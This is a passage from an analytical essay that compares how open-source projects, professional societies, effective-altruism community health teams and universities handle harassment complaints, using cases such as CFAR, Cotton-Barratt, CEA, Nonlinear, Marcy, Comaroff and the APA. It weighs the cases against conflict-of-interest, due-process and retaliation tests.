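Few projects have a procedure as detailed as the PSF's, and in many projects the people who write the code also deal with bad behaviour. For *Nip it in the Bud*, Hsieh, Kim and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 maintainers and moderators from ten projects, which ranged from a few dozen contributors to several thousand. The interviewees mostly described spam, rudeness and technical arguments in public threads, so the study is a better guide to who holds power in a project than to how the project would handle sexual harassment.

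Founders and maintainers often moderated smaller projects themselves. Six of the ten projects had designated moderators, usually because the community had grown and people were asking for them. Three of the largest also had a technical steering committee with authority over the moderators.

In a large project that the researchers call Apex, any member could volunteer as a moderator and joined the team if nobody objected within seven days. The steering committee renewed the moderators' positions each year and received a weekly report of their actions. Moderators could deal with outsiders as they saw fit. If a member of the organisation posted an unacceptable comment, moderators first had to ask that person to edit or delete it. Removing a collaborator, someone with permission to change the code, required a vote of the steering committee.

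One moderator said the committee had "a very strong bias towards inaction, by design", because a wrong technical decision does more damage than a delayed one. That makes sense for software, but delay also does damage when a collaborator is driving people away, and the people with the most influence in the project are the hardest to remove. The moderator also said that many committee members are very technical and don't like dealing with interpersonal issues.

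Apex's reporting method suits public arguments better than private misconduct. Members raise problems in a private repository open to roughly 500 to 600 collaborators. Flagging a heated thread there carries little risk, but a person being harassed by a collaborator could not use it without telling several hundred colleagues, probably including the harasser.

Hsieh and colleagues also found moderators mediating between contributors. One moderator recommended finding a moderator whom both sides respect. That person will often know both sides well. A mediator can therefore benefit from familiarity that would disqualify a decision-maker, at least when the dispute is a misunderstanding between equals.

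### Professional societies: a broad definition and a narrow reach

The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a society for Earth and space scientists, has a procedure much closer to a university's. Since *Scientific Integrity and Professional Ethics* (2017), AGU has classed harassment, bullying and discrimination as scientific misconduct, the same category as faking data. Its definition of bullying includes undermining people and excluding them professionally, so it covers some abuses of power that Title IX does not.

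Anyone may file a complaint with AGU, and the American Physical Society (APS) also accepts complaints from non-members. The respondent in an AGU complaint must be an AGU member, an author or speaker, or someone attending a meeting. AGU does not accept anonymous complaints. A third party may file on someone else's behalf but must name the target of the alleged misconduct, who should be willing to cooperate.

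AGU's power to investigate is much narrower than its definition of misconduct. A professor who bullies students in their own laboratory breaks the code, but AGU tells people to report conduct outside its programmes to the employer first, because it lacks the means to investigate. The 2017 policy reserves AGU's right to look into anything that might damage its reputation or the credibility of the field, but the detailed procedure covers only allegations directly connected to AGU's meetings, publications and other programmes.

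For everything else, the society mostly depends on another institution's findings. AGU's board may consider its own sanctions once another organisation has punished a member for scientific misconduct or a court has convicted them of a crime. A similar provision in the European Geosciences Union's *Code of Conduct* covers sanctions by universities, research bodies and other scientific associations. This means a society does not have to repeat an investigation for which it has neither staff nor access to witnesses. But a university may drop a Title IX case when a professor resigns, which leaves the society with no sanction to act on.

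Since 2018, AGU has partly closed this gap by requiring candidates for awards and leadership positions to disclose current formal complaints as well as past findings. A disclosure leads to a review but does not automatically disqualify the candidate. A professor who resigned before a finding and isn't seeking either can stay a member without telling AGU anything.

When AGU investigates, a former president normally chairs the ethics committee, and the current president appoints its members for each case. Committee members, outside experts and board members must step aside if they work on the same campus as either party, have worked closely with them, or have a family or personal relationship with them. Funding ties are not on this list, though AGU's general definition of a conflict covers financial interests.

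A large society can look for panellists in another specialism or country, but a small one has fewer people to choose from. At the National Association of Geoscience Teachers, the past president, the current president and the executive director hear complaints (NAGT, 2020). If one of them has a conflict, the executive committee picks a replacement from its own members, who presumably know the person they are replacing well.

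AGU's committee sends both parties all the information it has collected at least five business days before it meets, compared with at least 20 days under Title IX. AGU pays for both parties to travel to the meeting, and either may attend remotely. The respondent can answer the allegations there and may hire a lawyer. The committee then decides what happened and recommends a response, and the board chooses the sanction. The board can ask for more investigation but cannot reject the committee's findings, which limits its ability to protect a well-known colleague. But the board may act without the committee when it believes that an incident is serious enough to need immediate action or that AGU's reputation is at stake, so a respondent could lose most of these protections in the cases that attract publicity.

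The process is slow for a volunteer panel. The preliminary review can take 25 business days and the investigation 90 days, so about four months may pass before the board sees the case. The committee can also ask for an extension. In the meantime, AGU can bar the respondent from the complainant's talk or from an event, or provide an escort.

AGU's test for misconduct is poorly suited to harassment. AGU's Q&A page lists three requirements for any finding: a significant departure from the research community's accepted practices; intentional, knowing or reckless conduct; and proof by a preponderance of the evidence. But the 2017 policy applies this test only to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. If a committee applied it to harassment, a respondent could argue that crude jokes were accepted practice on fieldwork, and that defence would be stronger in disciplines with worse cultures.

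A respondent has 60 days to appeal, based on new evidence or a reconsideration of the existing evidence. The appeal goes to the board that imposed the sanction, which may send the finding back to the committee that made it, so no one new has to review the case. The policy gives this right to respondents and does not mention complainants.

AGU treats retaliation against people who report misconduct as misconduct, so it can punish a member who retaliates within its programmes. It also treats malicious allegations as misconduct. Everyone involved must keep the case confidential, even after it ends. This rule stops a respondent from campaigning against a complainant, but it may also stop the complainant from warning the respondent's next student. Universities cannot impose such silence under Title IX. AGU keeps harassment reports for up to ten years to help identify repeat offenders.

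AGU's heaviest sanctions are permanent expulsion, loss of awards, and lifelong bans from publishing in its journals or presenting at its meetings. In the most serious cases, AGU may also notify the respondent's employer. For an academic who relies on those journals and meetings, a ban could hurt far more than losing membership.

### The three designs side by side

In this table, "silent" means the body's published complaints procedure has no rule on the point. A separate document, such as a code of conduct, bylaw or staff handbook, could still contain one.

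| | Community health team (CEA) | Open-source project (PSF) | Professional society (AGU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the decision-maker | CEA employs the team | Working group votes in its own members | President appoints the committee for each case; board decides the sanction |
| Recusal | Handler with a tie to the respondent tries to pass the case on; silent on ties to the person reporting | Compulsory for ties to either side; no need to give a reason | Compulsory for ties to either side; also applies to the board |
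| Notice to the respondent | Only if the person reporting agrees, with some exceptions | After the vote | Before the full investigation |
| Access to evidence | Silent; respondent may get a summary if the person reporting agrees | Neutral description of the behaviour, without the name of the person reporting | All collected information, five business days before the meeting |
| Standard of proof | Silent | Silent | Preponderance, though the policy itself attaches it only to research fraud |
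| Appeal | Silent; team can review some cases again | Silent; group may reconsider if the respondent adds context | To the same board, within 60 days |
| Protection from retaliation | Confidentiality; silent on penalties for retaliation | Hides the name of the person reporting and discourages contact; silent on penalties for retaliation | Reprisals count as misconduct; escorts and exclusions at events |
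| Strongest sanction | Exclusion from CEA's events, plus warnings to other organisations | Permanent removal from the community, if its moderators agree | Permanent expulsion, loss of awards and lifelong bans from journals and meetings |

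## Case reports: community health teams

CEA's policies leave many decisions to whoever handles a complaint, so an outsider can't tell from the rules how a case will go. Four cases that became public between 2018 and 2026 give a better idea. CEA's community health team was in charge of only one of them, the Cotton-Barratt case. In the others, a volunteer panel judged the complaint, an employer told the team to stay out, and a private individual investigated an organisation that nobody had authority over.

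### CFAR's dispute panel

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on clear thinking, which many people in AI safety have attended. In 2017 it appointed three volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, to an Alumni Community Disputes Council. The council heard complaints and advised CFAR's leaders on whether to exclude people from events.

In January 2018 a former partner of a man whom CFAR's statements call Brent complained to the council that he had been abusive. Brent had attended CFAR workshops and helped at other events. In April the council recommended against a ban, and CFAR's leaders accepted this without knowing what the complaint alleged. CFAR explained the following year that the council had left the allegations out of its report to protect people's privacy, and that the report instead repeated Brent's stories about himself and "largely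 read like a pro-Brent press release".

Leaving out names would have given the complainant some protection, but without the allegations, the people with the power to ban someone had nothing to base a decision on.

In September 2018 three posts on Medium accused the respondent of abuse. The council had already heard most of what was in one post, but not what was in the other two. It emailed details of its investigation to a number of people in the community, naming the complainant and wrongly claiming that the posts contained nothing new. Two days later CFAR apologised, dissolved the council and provisionally banned the respondent. It called the ban a sensible precaution for any allegation of this kind, "proven or not". By 2019 CFAR considered the allegations credible and believed that he had abused at least two partners. He did not respond to journalists' requests for comment in 2023.

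The procedure had little protection against conflicts of interest. Some CFAR staff were friends with the respondent. According to CFAR, he had said that he sought out these friendships to raise his social standing. One of these staff members' colleagues sat on the council, which reported to their bosses. CFAR does not mention any rule on recusal in its account.

The complainant did not get a proper investigation. The council had no policy on when to contact a respondent's other former partners, who could have confirmed or contradicted the account. CFAR blamed itself for not making sure that the council researched how to investigate abuse. It is harder to judge whether the respondent was treated fairly in the end. CFAR had promised that an improved process would revisit the provisional ban, but it later reported a conclusion without describing a second hearing.

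The council's email was an even worse failure to guard against retaliation, because it went to people who might know the respondent and identified someone who had relied on the council's discretion. CFAR also took no effective interim measures, and the respondent came to at least two of its parties after the complaint.

CFAR had missed earlier warnings too. Several staff had found the respondent manipulative and kept him out of some events, but only case by case, with no formal policy. In 2017 he helped at a summer programme for high-school students and invited one of them, a minor, to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival. Other staff stepped in, and the student does not believe they were harmed. CFAR stopped inviting him to youth programmes but still let him attend other events.

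CFAR concluded that it had undervalued procedures that work even when someone is manipulating the people who run them. For example, a rule that investigators always look for other witnesses doesn't depend on the investigator already being suspicious. It is doubtful how far CFAR applied the lesson. Its president later acknowledged that adults should not expect it to vet its environment particularly reliably.

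CFAR invited people to send feedback to Julia Wise, a community liaison at CEA, if they preferred to write to an outsider. Two years later, Wise received a complaint about one of her friends.

### The Cotton-Barratt case

In 2021 a woman told Wise about her dealings with Owen Cotton-Barratt several years earlier. He had arranged for her to fly to the UK for a job interview, and she had been surprised to learn that she would be staying at his home. She said that he made a sexually explicit remark about himself when she arrived. By the time she spoke to Wise, he was on the board of the charity that housed CEA. That charity later became the British half of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of organisations with separate boards in the UK and the US.

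Wise described what she did next in a comment on the announcement by the EV UK board (Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues). She told the woman that she and Cotton-Barratt were friends. The woman thought it unhealthy that people with power were so closely connected, but she and Wise went ahead because neither could think of a better option. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues, and he apologised to the woman, who wrote to Wise that she felt relieved and appreciated the help.

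The case would have been a success if the only aim had been to do what this complainant asked. But Wise learned of four situations involving different women. She heard about one from a third party, though Cotton-Barratt supplied nearly all the details, and discovered another by asking a woman on a hunch. Neither seemed as serious to Wise as the job interview, but she later wrote that she should have taken the pattern more seriously. Cotton-Barratt himself told her about the most recent one a few months before the case became public, and she did not contact the woman involved. Much of Wise's information came from the respondent.

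Two board members knew part of the story. Wise had told Toby Ord, who was then on the EV UK board, but she spoke to him in his capacity as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at an Oxford research institute. She had also told her manager, Nicole Ross, who sat on the EV US board, that there were concerns. The complainant had not asked Wise to keep the matter from the boards, and they had not discussed whether to tell them.

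On 3 February 2023, TIME published *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023), which reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had described harassment, coercion or sexual assault. One account described the job interview without naming anyone. Wise told both full boards that day who that account was about, and later wrote that the article had made her realise she hadn't dealt with everything properly. Cotton-Barratt resigned from the board on 11 February. According to Zabel and colleagues, his account of the incident differed from TIME's "in scope and emphasis", but he agreed that he had made significant mistakes.

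#### The law firm's investigation

The EV boards hired a law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, to examine Cotton-Barratt's conduct and the community health team's response. The investigators read messages from the time and interviewed him, Wise, Ross, Ord and several women whom Wise knew to have had relevant dealings with Cotton-Barratt. Only the boards and their legal teams saw the full report, which left out the detailed interview notes to protect the women's anonymity. Ross stepped aside from the EV US board's part in the process.

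The boards announced their findings in early 2024. EV stated that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them were upset by it. Some of this happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. The boards found that in at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman after being asked to stop. They unanimously concluded that he had caused substantial harm, and that he should have foreseen at least part of it.

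They banned him from EV's activities for two years, starting from his resignation. The ban covered jobs, volunteering, events and membership of shared offices, but he could still post on the EA Forum. He also had to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning, and to ask the boards' permission before attending an overnight event. The boards announced the ban about halfway through the two years, though CEA had already been keeping him out of its events. EV was also about to split into independent organisations, each of which could later decide whether to admit him.

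Cotton-Barratt replied that his actions were "wrong and harmful", that he deeply regretted them and that he would respect the restrictions. He thought the findings gave a broadly accurate first impression and published a separate document with his view of each. When the boards showed him a draft of their statement, he told them he was confused by the finding that he had continued unwanted contact.

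The boards also found that the community health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. The boards had no clear evidence that Wise's friendship with Cotton-Barratt had biased her, but the team had no formal way to hand the case to someone else. It had no policy on when to tell the boards, and hardly anyone checked Wise's decisions. It also had not tried hard enough to get more information from at least one of the women. The boards considered suspending or dismissing members of the team but decided against it.

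#### How the case did on the three tests

The original handling failed to avoid two conflicts of interest. Wise was a friend of the respondent, who also helped govern the charity that housed her employer. One commenter on the board's announcement thought the second tie was reason enough to bring in someone from outside CEA. Wise disclosed the friendship to the complainant, but disclosure is of little use to someone who has no one else to report to. The law firm fixed part of this problem by gathering the evidence independently, but the boards still made the decision, and Cotton-Barratt had sat on one of them until a year earlier.

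He got more due process than CEA's usual procedure offers. Investigators interviewed him, and he read a draft of the public statement, which the boards adjusted slightly in response to comments. But he never saw the full report, EV's statement gives no standard of proof, and the only appeal it mentions concerns his return after the ban. The women could not read or respond to the report either.

Most of these limits protected the women from retaliation. They had taken part voluntarily, and several had asked for anonymity. But the limits also meant that the boards published conclusions without much of the evidence, so EV advised readers to give the statement less weight. Confidentiality can also keep colleagues from seeing a pattern, as it had earlier with Ross's manager-level knowledge and Wise's separate conversations.

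The publicity affected other people's willingness to report, in both directions. A woman commenting anonymously on the announcement thought the community was taking revenge on Cotton-Barratt. Another replied that she would now never report anything to the community health team, because disproportionate reactions discourage openness. When the findings came out a year later, a woman who had found Cotton-Barratt supportive defended him, and another commenter objected that such defences discourage complainants from speaking up. These are only a few comments, but they suggest that some potential complainants can find a sanction too harsh while others find it too lenient.

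#### The lessons the team drew

Wise said she wished she had asked the women's permission to get a second opinion or pass the case to a colleague, heard the woman's side of the most recent incident, told Cotton-Barratt exactly what to change, and raised her concerns earlier and more clearly with CEA and EV.

The boards ordered the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to involve senior people, subject to approval by EV's lawyers. The team had also spent months reviewing this case and others. Its caseworkers now met monthly to check whether they were following their agreed practices. For one difficult case, two of them wrote down their questions and proposals separately before comparing notes, which makes it harder for one person's friendship or first impression to decide the outcome. Wise acknowledged that this takes longer. The team was developing a way to get independent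 opinions on complaints about EV's leaders or anyone else with power over the team.

EV's boards began asking the team about board candidates before appointing them. That check could not have caught the job-interview complaint, because Wise received it after Cotton-Barratt had joined the board in 2020. The check also works only if the team's members share what they know, and most of Wise's colleagues learned of the concerns after the TIME article.

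One commenter asked how the team would notice a different kind of mistake before it became just as damaging. Wise answered that advice from other caseworkers and managers had already helped in various situations. That answer is reasonable as long as someone on the team has the case, but such advice does not help when the team's own employer takes the case away.

### A complaint inside CEA

Most of the reforms after 2023 dealt with the community health team. CEA also has about 50 employees of its own, and both parties in the next case worked there. Nearly everything public about the case comes from the complainant and a reply by CEA's chief executive. Neither the document at the centre of the case nor the two investigators' reports are public.

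#### The complainant's account

In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026) wrote that in November 2024 a colleague sent human resources, the chief executive and three other people a document about her. The document included a sexualised description of her rape, which had nothing to do with work, and speculation about her mental health. It also mentioned that he had twice asked her out. At least 11 employees eventually had access to it. She found out only because a recipient told her, despite worrying about getting into trouble for it.

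She contacted the community health team. By her account, the team tried to step in, but CEA told it not to get involved in a human resources matter, and human resources staff said they would handle it. Her partner added that the team had first arranged for the two employees to work in separate rooms. She then heard nothing, and nine months after the document first circulated, she made a formal complaint to CEA's legal team.

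The team therefore knew about the problem and had started to act on it. It stopped because it had no authority over an employment dispute at CEA and worked for the organisation that told it to stay out. The chief executive's reply does not mention the team, so there is no second account of that conversation.

CEA opened an investigation in August 2025. Its own lawyers conducted the interviews, and an outside lawyer decided in October that the conduct was harassment. CEA ordered the two employees to have no contact, announced training and policy changes, and took other steps it would not disclose. It still planned to invite both to the same events, including the conferences the complainant organised. She recalls staff suggesting "designated walking paths" and "assigned meal times" for their shared office. She resigned and appealed to the board.

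The board appointed a second investigator, who reached a stronger conclusion. He found that the conduct was sexual harassment under UK equality law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. According to the complainant, he saw no evidence that managers had recognised the conduct as sexual harassment and ignored it.

She wrote that after the appeal, CEA began a process that led to the respondent's resignation. The chief executive apologised to her in writing, and CEA hired an experienced human resources manager. She agreed not to sue in return for compensation, and CEA agreed to leave out a confidentiality clause. She appreciated that CEA had never tried to stop her from writing about the case.

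The respondent is anonymous, and his side is public only second-hand. CEA's lawyers told the complainant that he had been trying to work out whether to stay at CEA and that the document was about more than her. As far as she knows, he never apologised.

#### The chief executive's reply

The chief executive apologised publicly and accepted that CEA, including himself, had made serious mistakes. He wrote that the respondent had brought the document to human resources as a complaint about a colleague's behaviour, without saying which colleague. CEA was obliged to keep such complaints confidential, evaluate them seriously and not retaliate against whoever made them. Staff had focused on the respondent's concerns and failed to investigate the rest of the document. He agreed that CEA should have investigated without waiting for the complainant to ask, and said that legal limits prevented him from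 answering many questions.

The complainant did not accept this explanation. She pointed out that the respondent had sent the document to people outside human resources, so it was no longer simply a confidential complaint. She thought human resources should have restricted the document, asked him to rewrite it without other employees' personal information, and then treated his complaint and his conduct as separate matters.

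Her suggestion addresses the problem the chief executive described. A ban on retaliation protects people from punishment for complaining, but it doesn't have to excuse harassment in the complaint itself. Title IX similarly lets a university punish a deliberate lie without punishing the act of reporting. An organisation that doesn't make this distinction may end up protecting whoever writes to human resources first.

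#### Why the outcome changed

CEA's response was much stronger after the appeal, but outsiders can't tell why. The second investigator had made a more serious finding and criticised CEA's handling of the case. Some weeks before the appeal ended, the complainant had also told a board member that she intended to write publicly. A senior man in the community had contacted the chief executive to express concern. All of this happened before the complainant learned of the new measures, so the order of events doesn't show which of them mattered. She wrote that she could not know either, and the chief executive's reply does not explain the change.

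The appeal worked as it should if the finding changed the outcome. But if the prospect of publicity changed it, an equally strong complaint from someone unwilling to go public might have ended with the no-contact order. CEA could have reduced this doubt by recording its reasons for each decision at the time, even if it showed them only to the parties.

#### How the case did on the three tests

By the complainant's account, CEA's lawyers decided not to investigate the managers who had received the document, because they wanted to finish quickly for her benefit. Under CEA's policy, managers who failed to act on suspected harassment would face discipline. The recipients of the document included the chief executive, so the people running the investigation were deciding whether to examine their own boss. Asking an outside lawyer for the final decision did not remove this conflict of interest,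 because CEA's staff had chosen the lawyer's questions. An investigator appointed by the board was in a better position.

On due process, the complainant could not read the document before the first decision and has since seen only a summary. The second investigator criticised this. The lawyers considered only harassment, rather than sexual harassment, because she had not specifically asked them to apply the sexual harassment test. Complainants can't reasonably be expected to know which legal category to request. There is too little information to say whether the respondent had a fair chance to defend himself, particularly in the process that ended in his resignation.

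There is no public evidence that anyone punished the complainant for her report. But she effectively lost her job, because she felt unable to stay in the same office as the respondent, and a colleague was afraid to be known as the person who had told her. Separate walking paths were hardly practical in a shared office. It would have been easier to let one employee work from home or to keep the respondent away from events he didn't need to attend.

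The complainant noted that CEA had already updated its anti-harassment policy after the earlier scandal, and doubted that policies were the main problem. The failure in 2024 does seem to have been more basic, since several senior people read the document and none started an investigation.

### An outsider investigates Nonlinear

Nonlinear is a small organisation that supports AI safety projects. In March 2023 a commenter on the EA Forum wrote that people had reported concerns to CEA about Nonlinear's treatment of employees. Another commenter replied that several people were looking into the matter but that no governing body could force Nonlinear to do anything.

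One of the people looking into it had helped run a shared office for people in the field. Over several months he interviewed former employees and others who had dealt with Nonlinear, and in September 2023 he published a long post about what they told him. His two main sources, whom he gave pseudonyms, had lived and travelled with the founders while working for them. They alleged poor pay, a lack of separation between work and private life, and intimidation. He warned readers that he had searched for negative information rather than tried to give a balanced picture.

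He paid each of the two sources $5,000. Payment can compensate people for the many hours and the stress of an investigation, and it may allow someone without savings to take part. It also gives readers reason to wonder whether a source would have said the same thing for free. An organisation can reduce this problem by paying both sides fixed expenses, as AGU does when it covers the parties' travel to a hearing.

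The investigator spoke to Nonlinear's founders for about three hours shortly before publication. They disputed much of what he put to them and asked for another week to collect evidence. He declined, and one of the founders threatened to sue him for libel if he published the post as it stood.

In December 2023 Nonlinear published a reply of more than a hundred pages, with messages and other records. It denied most of the allegations, including one that an employee who was ill had struggled to get vegan food. Nonlinear produced messages that it said showed people offering and buying such food. Readers disagreed about how much the messages proved, but the investigator could have examined this kind of factual dispute before publishing.

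Critics of the investigation mainly objected that the investigator refused to wait for Nonlinear's reply. Thousands of people had formed an opinion before they could read it, and an organisation that depends on a few donors may not survive three months of suspicion. One critic showed his own article to several people before publishing it, including a member of CEA's community health team, and made changes in response. The investigator's defenders answered that his sources feared retaliation, that Nonlinear had already had a chance to respond, and that further delay gave it more time to pressure the sources.

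The sources' fear was a good reason to secure their messages and written statements before contacting Nonlinear. It was a weaker reason to refuse another week once those were secured, because the founders already knew about the investigation. Under Title IX, both sides get at least ten days to respond to the evidence, even when they still work in the same laboratory.

On the three tests, the investigation had only the safeguards its author chose. He picked the case, gathered the evidence, paid the sources and decided what to publish, and nobody was responsible for checking him for conflicts of interest. The founders knew the main allegations before publication, but they did not get to examine the evidence, and they had no impartial decision-maker and no appeal. The false names hid the sources from the public but not from the founders, who had employed so few people that they knew at once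 who was speaking.

He did, however, get further than any official body had. People heard the sources' complaint, and Nonlinear had to answer it in detail. A community health team could have run a fairer process, with a separate investigator and a fixed deadline for replies, but Nonlinear could have ignored it. As long as nobody has the authority to investigate an independent organisation, someone determined enough will probably do it in public.

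### Why the public record is mostly failures

People wrote about these cases because something had gone wrong, while well-handled cases usually stay private, so the known cases can make a team look worse than it is. For example, if a team handles 90 of 100 cases well, and one in five badly handled cases becomes public compared with one in a hundred of the others, the public would hear on average about two failures and 0.9 successes. More than two-thirds of the known cases would be failures. For a team that handled only half of its 100 cases well, the figure would be about 95%. An outsider who has heard of three or four bad cases cannot easily tell these two teams apart without knowing how many cases there were and how likely each kind was to become public.

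More testimony alone will not solve this. In *Discrimination in AI safety*, Lorenz (October 2026) called for confidential incident reports. These may reveal failures that nobody has written about, but they will still leave out most of the cases that went well.

The record is also skewed toward one kind of failure. In the CFAR, Cotton-Barratt and CEA cases, the people in charge did too little, and a complainant eventually noticed and could say so. When a community health team does too much, for example by warning an employer about someone because of a false report, the respondent may know only that they didn't get the job and never learn that a complaint existed.

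## Case reports: universities and professional societies

Unlike CEA's community health team, a university can dismiss the person it finds responsible. But none of the four professors accused in the cases below was dismissed. Geoffrey Marcy of Berkeley, Tao Li of the University of Florida and Lawrence Summers of Harvard resigned, and John Comaroff, also of Harvard, retired. Professional societies expelled or banned Marcy, Li and Summers. A fifth case concerns the American Psychological Association, whose ethics office worked closely with the employer of some of the psychologists it had to judge.

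### Berkeley and Geoffrey Marcy

Geoffrey Marcy, an astronomer at the University of California, Berkeley, helped pioneer the search for planets outside the solar system. In June 2015, after a six-month investigation, the university concluded that he had broken its rules on sexual harassment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Berkeley astronomer accused of sexually harassing students resigns* (2015), the university upheld complaints that he had groped, kissed, touched and massaged female students. Physics Today's *UC Berkeley releases report on Geoffrey Marcy sexual harassment investigation* (2015) dates the earliest of the four formal complaints to April 2011.

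Berkeley responded by giving Marcy rules for his future behaviour and warning him that it could suspend or dismiss him if he broke them. It imposed no other discipline and made no public announcement.

*Famous Berkeley Astronomer Violated Sexual Harassment Policies Over Many Years* (Ghorayshi, 2015) made the finding public on 9 October. The university at first defended its response, according to CapRadio's *UC Berkeley Says Astronomer Was Appropriately Disciplined* (2015). But 19 senior members of the astronomy faculty, including the department's interim chair, asked it to reconsider. In their view, Marcy "cannot perform the function of a faculty member" (Physics World, *Berkeley astronomers question future of Geoffrey Marcy after harassment charge*). He resigned on 14 October, although the findings had not changed since June.

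To explain the mild response, the chancellor and provost said they could not dismiss a professor without a full hearing before a faculty committee, which would have required clear and convincing evidence and applied a three-year time limit. The incidents dated from 2001 to 2010, so the time limit might have ended the case before anyone weighed the evidence. Under the 2020 Title IX rule, a university must use one standard of proof in all its sexual harassment cases, which removes part of this obstacle.

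Berkeley also had a reason to keep him, as he was a contender for the Nobel Prize according to BuzzFeed News. There is no public proof that this affected the decision, but everyone who chose the response worked for Berkeley.

Marcy apologised publicly but denied some of the findings. A leaked version of the investigators' report appeared on BuzzFeed News in October, according to Physics Today, but Berkeley did not release it until December, after *Nature* and other publications had filed public records requests. Students at San Francisco State University, his previous employer, had also accused him of harassment, and several said it was part of the reason they had left science, according to BuzzFeed News.

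The National Academy of Sciences (NAS), an honorary society that had elected Marcy in 2002, had no rule for expelling members for misconduct until 2019, and more than a year passed before anyone used it. Freethought Blogs' *National Academy of Sciences expels scientist* (2021) quotes a news report that a French scientist filed a complaint in autumn 2020, after reading about Marcy and three other members in the press. NAS removed Marcy on 24 May 2021, almost six years after Berkeley's finding. He was the first member it had expelled for misconduct in its 158 years.

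The National Academy of Sciences (NAS) does not investigate misconduct complaints itself. According to its *Conduct Review Outcomes*, a complaint must be based on the result of an investigation by a body with jurisdiction, usually an employer, a journal or a funder. Berkeley had reached its conclusion before Marcy resigned, so NAS had a finding to act on.

Publishing an expulsion also carries a legal risk, even when another institution established the facts. Offord reports in *NAS Considers Expulsion of Two Scientists for Sexual Harassment* that an archaeologist whom NAS also expelled later sued it and its president for defamation.

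### Harvard and John Comaroff

In 2020 the Chronicle of Higher Education and Harvard's student newspaper reported allegations that Comaroff, a professor of anthropology, had harassed three graduate students. Harvard then put him on paid leave and investigated, according to Harvard Magazine's *Students Sue Harvard Over Harassment*.

Harvard's office for sexual harassment complaints ran one inquiry, and the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which employed him, ran another under its professional conduct rules. In January 2022 Harvard announced that his verbal conduct had broken both the sexual harassment rules and the professional conduct rules. It placed him on unpaid leave for a semester and restricted him from teaching and taking on new advisees as he normally would.

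Comaroff's lawyers said that he had never harassed or retaliated against any student. They said the only harassment the first inquiry found was a warning he gave a student about violence she might face during fieldwork, which he had meant as safety advice. They also argued that the second inquiry re-examined the same matters without basic due process. That objection deserves some weight, because a respondent who wins on most points gains very little if the university can investigate again under a different policy. But the Title IX definition of harassment excludes much abuse of power, and a second set of rules may be the only way to address it.

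Thirty-eight Harvard professors signed an open letter that praised Comaroff as a colleague and questioned the sanctions. Within days, three graduate students sued the university in a complaint that detailed the allegations. Nearly all the signatories then withdrew their support. They wrote that they had lacked full information about the case and had failed to appreciate how the letter would affect students.

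The 38 professors who signed the letter knew Comaroff but had not seen the evidence. Confidential proceedings keep the evidence from colleagues, who are most likely to hear their friend's account. The letter could frighten students even if nobody intended it as retaliation, because professors who would write references, sit on hiring committees and review grants had publicly taken a side.

In the lawsuit, which was partly about retaliation, the students accused Harvard of ignoring years of complaints. They alleged that Comaroff had kissed and groped students and threatened to sabotage their careers if they reported him (TimesLIVE, *Harvard settles lawsuit alleging it ignored sexual harassment*, 2024). He denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. In August 2024, after months of mediation, the parties reached a confidential settlement and agreed to end the case "without costs and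 with prejudice" (Robinson, 2024), which means the students cannot bring the same claims again.

Neither the dismissal nor the settlement shows which side was right, because plaintiffs who settle routinely give up the right to sue again, and defendants often pay to avoid a trial they might win. WSWS (2024), a socialist news site that had defended Comaroff, nevertheless wrote that the dismissal "effectively vindicates" him. The students' lawyers said their clients could now "move on with their lives and careers", according to ABC News' *Harvard and graduate students settle sexual harassment lawsuit*. The allegations had first appeared in print four years earlier.

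### The American Psychological Association and the Pentagon

The American Psychological Association (APA) had a different kind of conflict of interest because it involved a whole government department. After the September 2001 attacks, psychologists advised the US military and the CIA on interrogating detainees. The APA wrote guidelines on whether its members could ethically do this work and also received complaints about individual psychologists who had done it.

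In 2014, amid press reports that the American Psychological Association (APA) had cooperated with the government, its board hired a law firm to investigate. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) concluded that senior APA officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the guidelines loose. It found that their main motive was to "curry favor" with the department (quoted in Truthout's *Psychologists Who Collaborated on Torture Program May Face Ethics Charges*). The APA had an interest in the military's goodwill because the military employs many psychologists.

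According to Sutton (2015), in *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'*, the review also found that the APA had improperly handled complaints against prominent national security psychologists. Stephen Behnke directed the ethics office, which worked with military psychologists on the guidelines and also handled complaints about military psychologists. In one case, a psychologist filed a complaint against another who had taken part in an interrogation at Guantánamo Bay. The APA closed the complaint without bringing charges at the end of 2013, more than six years after it was filed.

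Some of the ties were personal. Hoffman and colleagues noted that a senior APA official joined the discussions on the guidelines while married to an Army psychologist who had worked at Guantánamo. The Python Software Foundation's recusal rule would have covered that marriage. A rule for the other ties is harder to write, because most of the people involved were doing their jobs. Aalbers and Teo, in *The American Psychological Association and the torture complex*, describe an ordinary bureaucracy that took great care to keep its ethics policies from conflicting with the Pentagon's.

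A psychologist on the task force that drafted the 2005 guidelines later publicly criticised how much influence the military had over the group. A former APA president responded by commenting on her upbringing and family, the Guardian reported in 2015.

The people the review criticised rejected it. Behnke left the APA after it received the report. He hired Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, who called the action against him unfair and unfounded. In 2017 Behnke, another former official and three retired Army psychologists sued the APA and the law firm for defamation. They argued that the military already had rules against abusive interrogation when the APA wrote its guidelines, and that the report had ignored or misrepresented those rules.

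If they are right, the loose guidelines did much less harm than the report implied, and the word "collusion" is unfair to people who were coordinating two sets of rules. But their argument about the guidelines doesn't justify letting the office that had negotiated with the military also decide whether to charge the military's psychologists. The APA could have sent those complaints to an outside panel at the start, years before a law firm examined them in a report of more than 500 pages.

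### The ISCA inquiries

The International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA) is a leading conference for processor designers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, an engineering society, sponsor it. Papers go through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's names.

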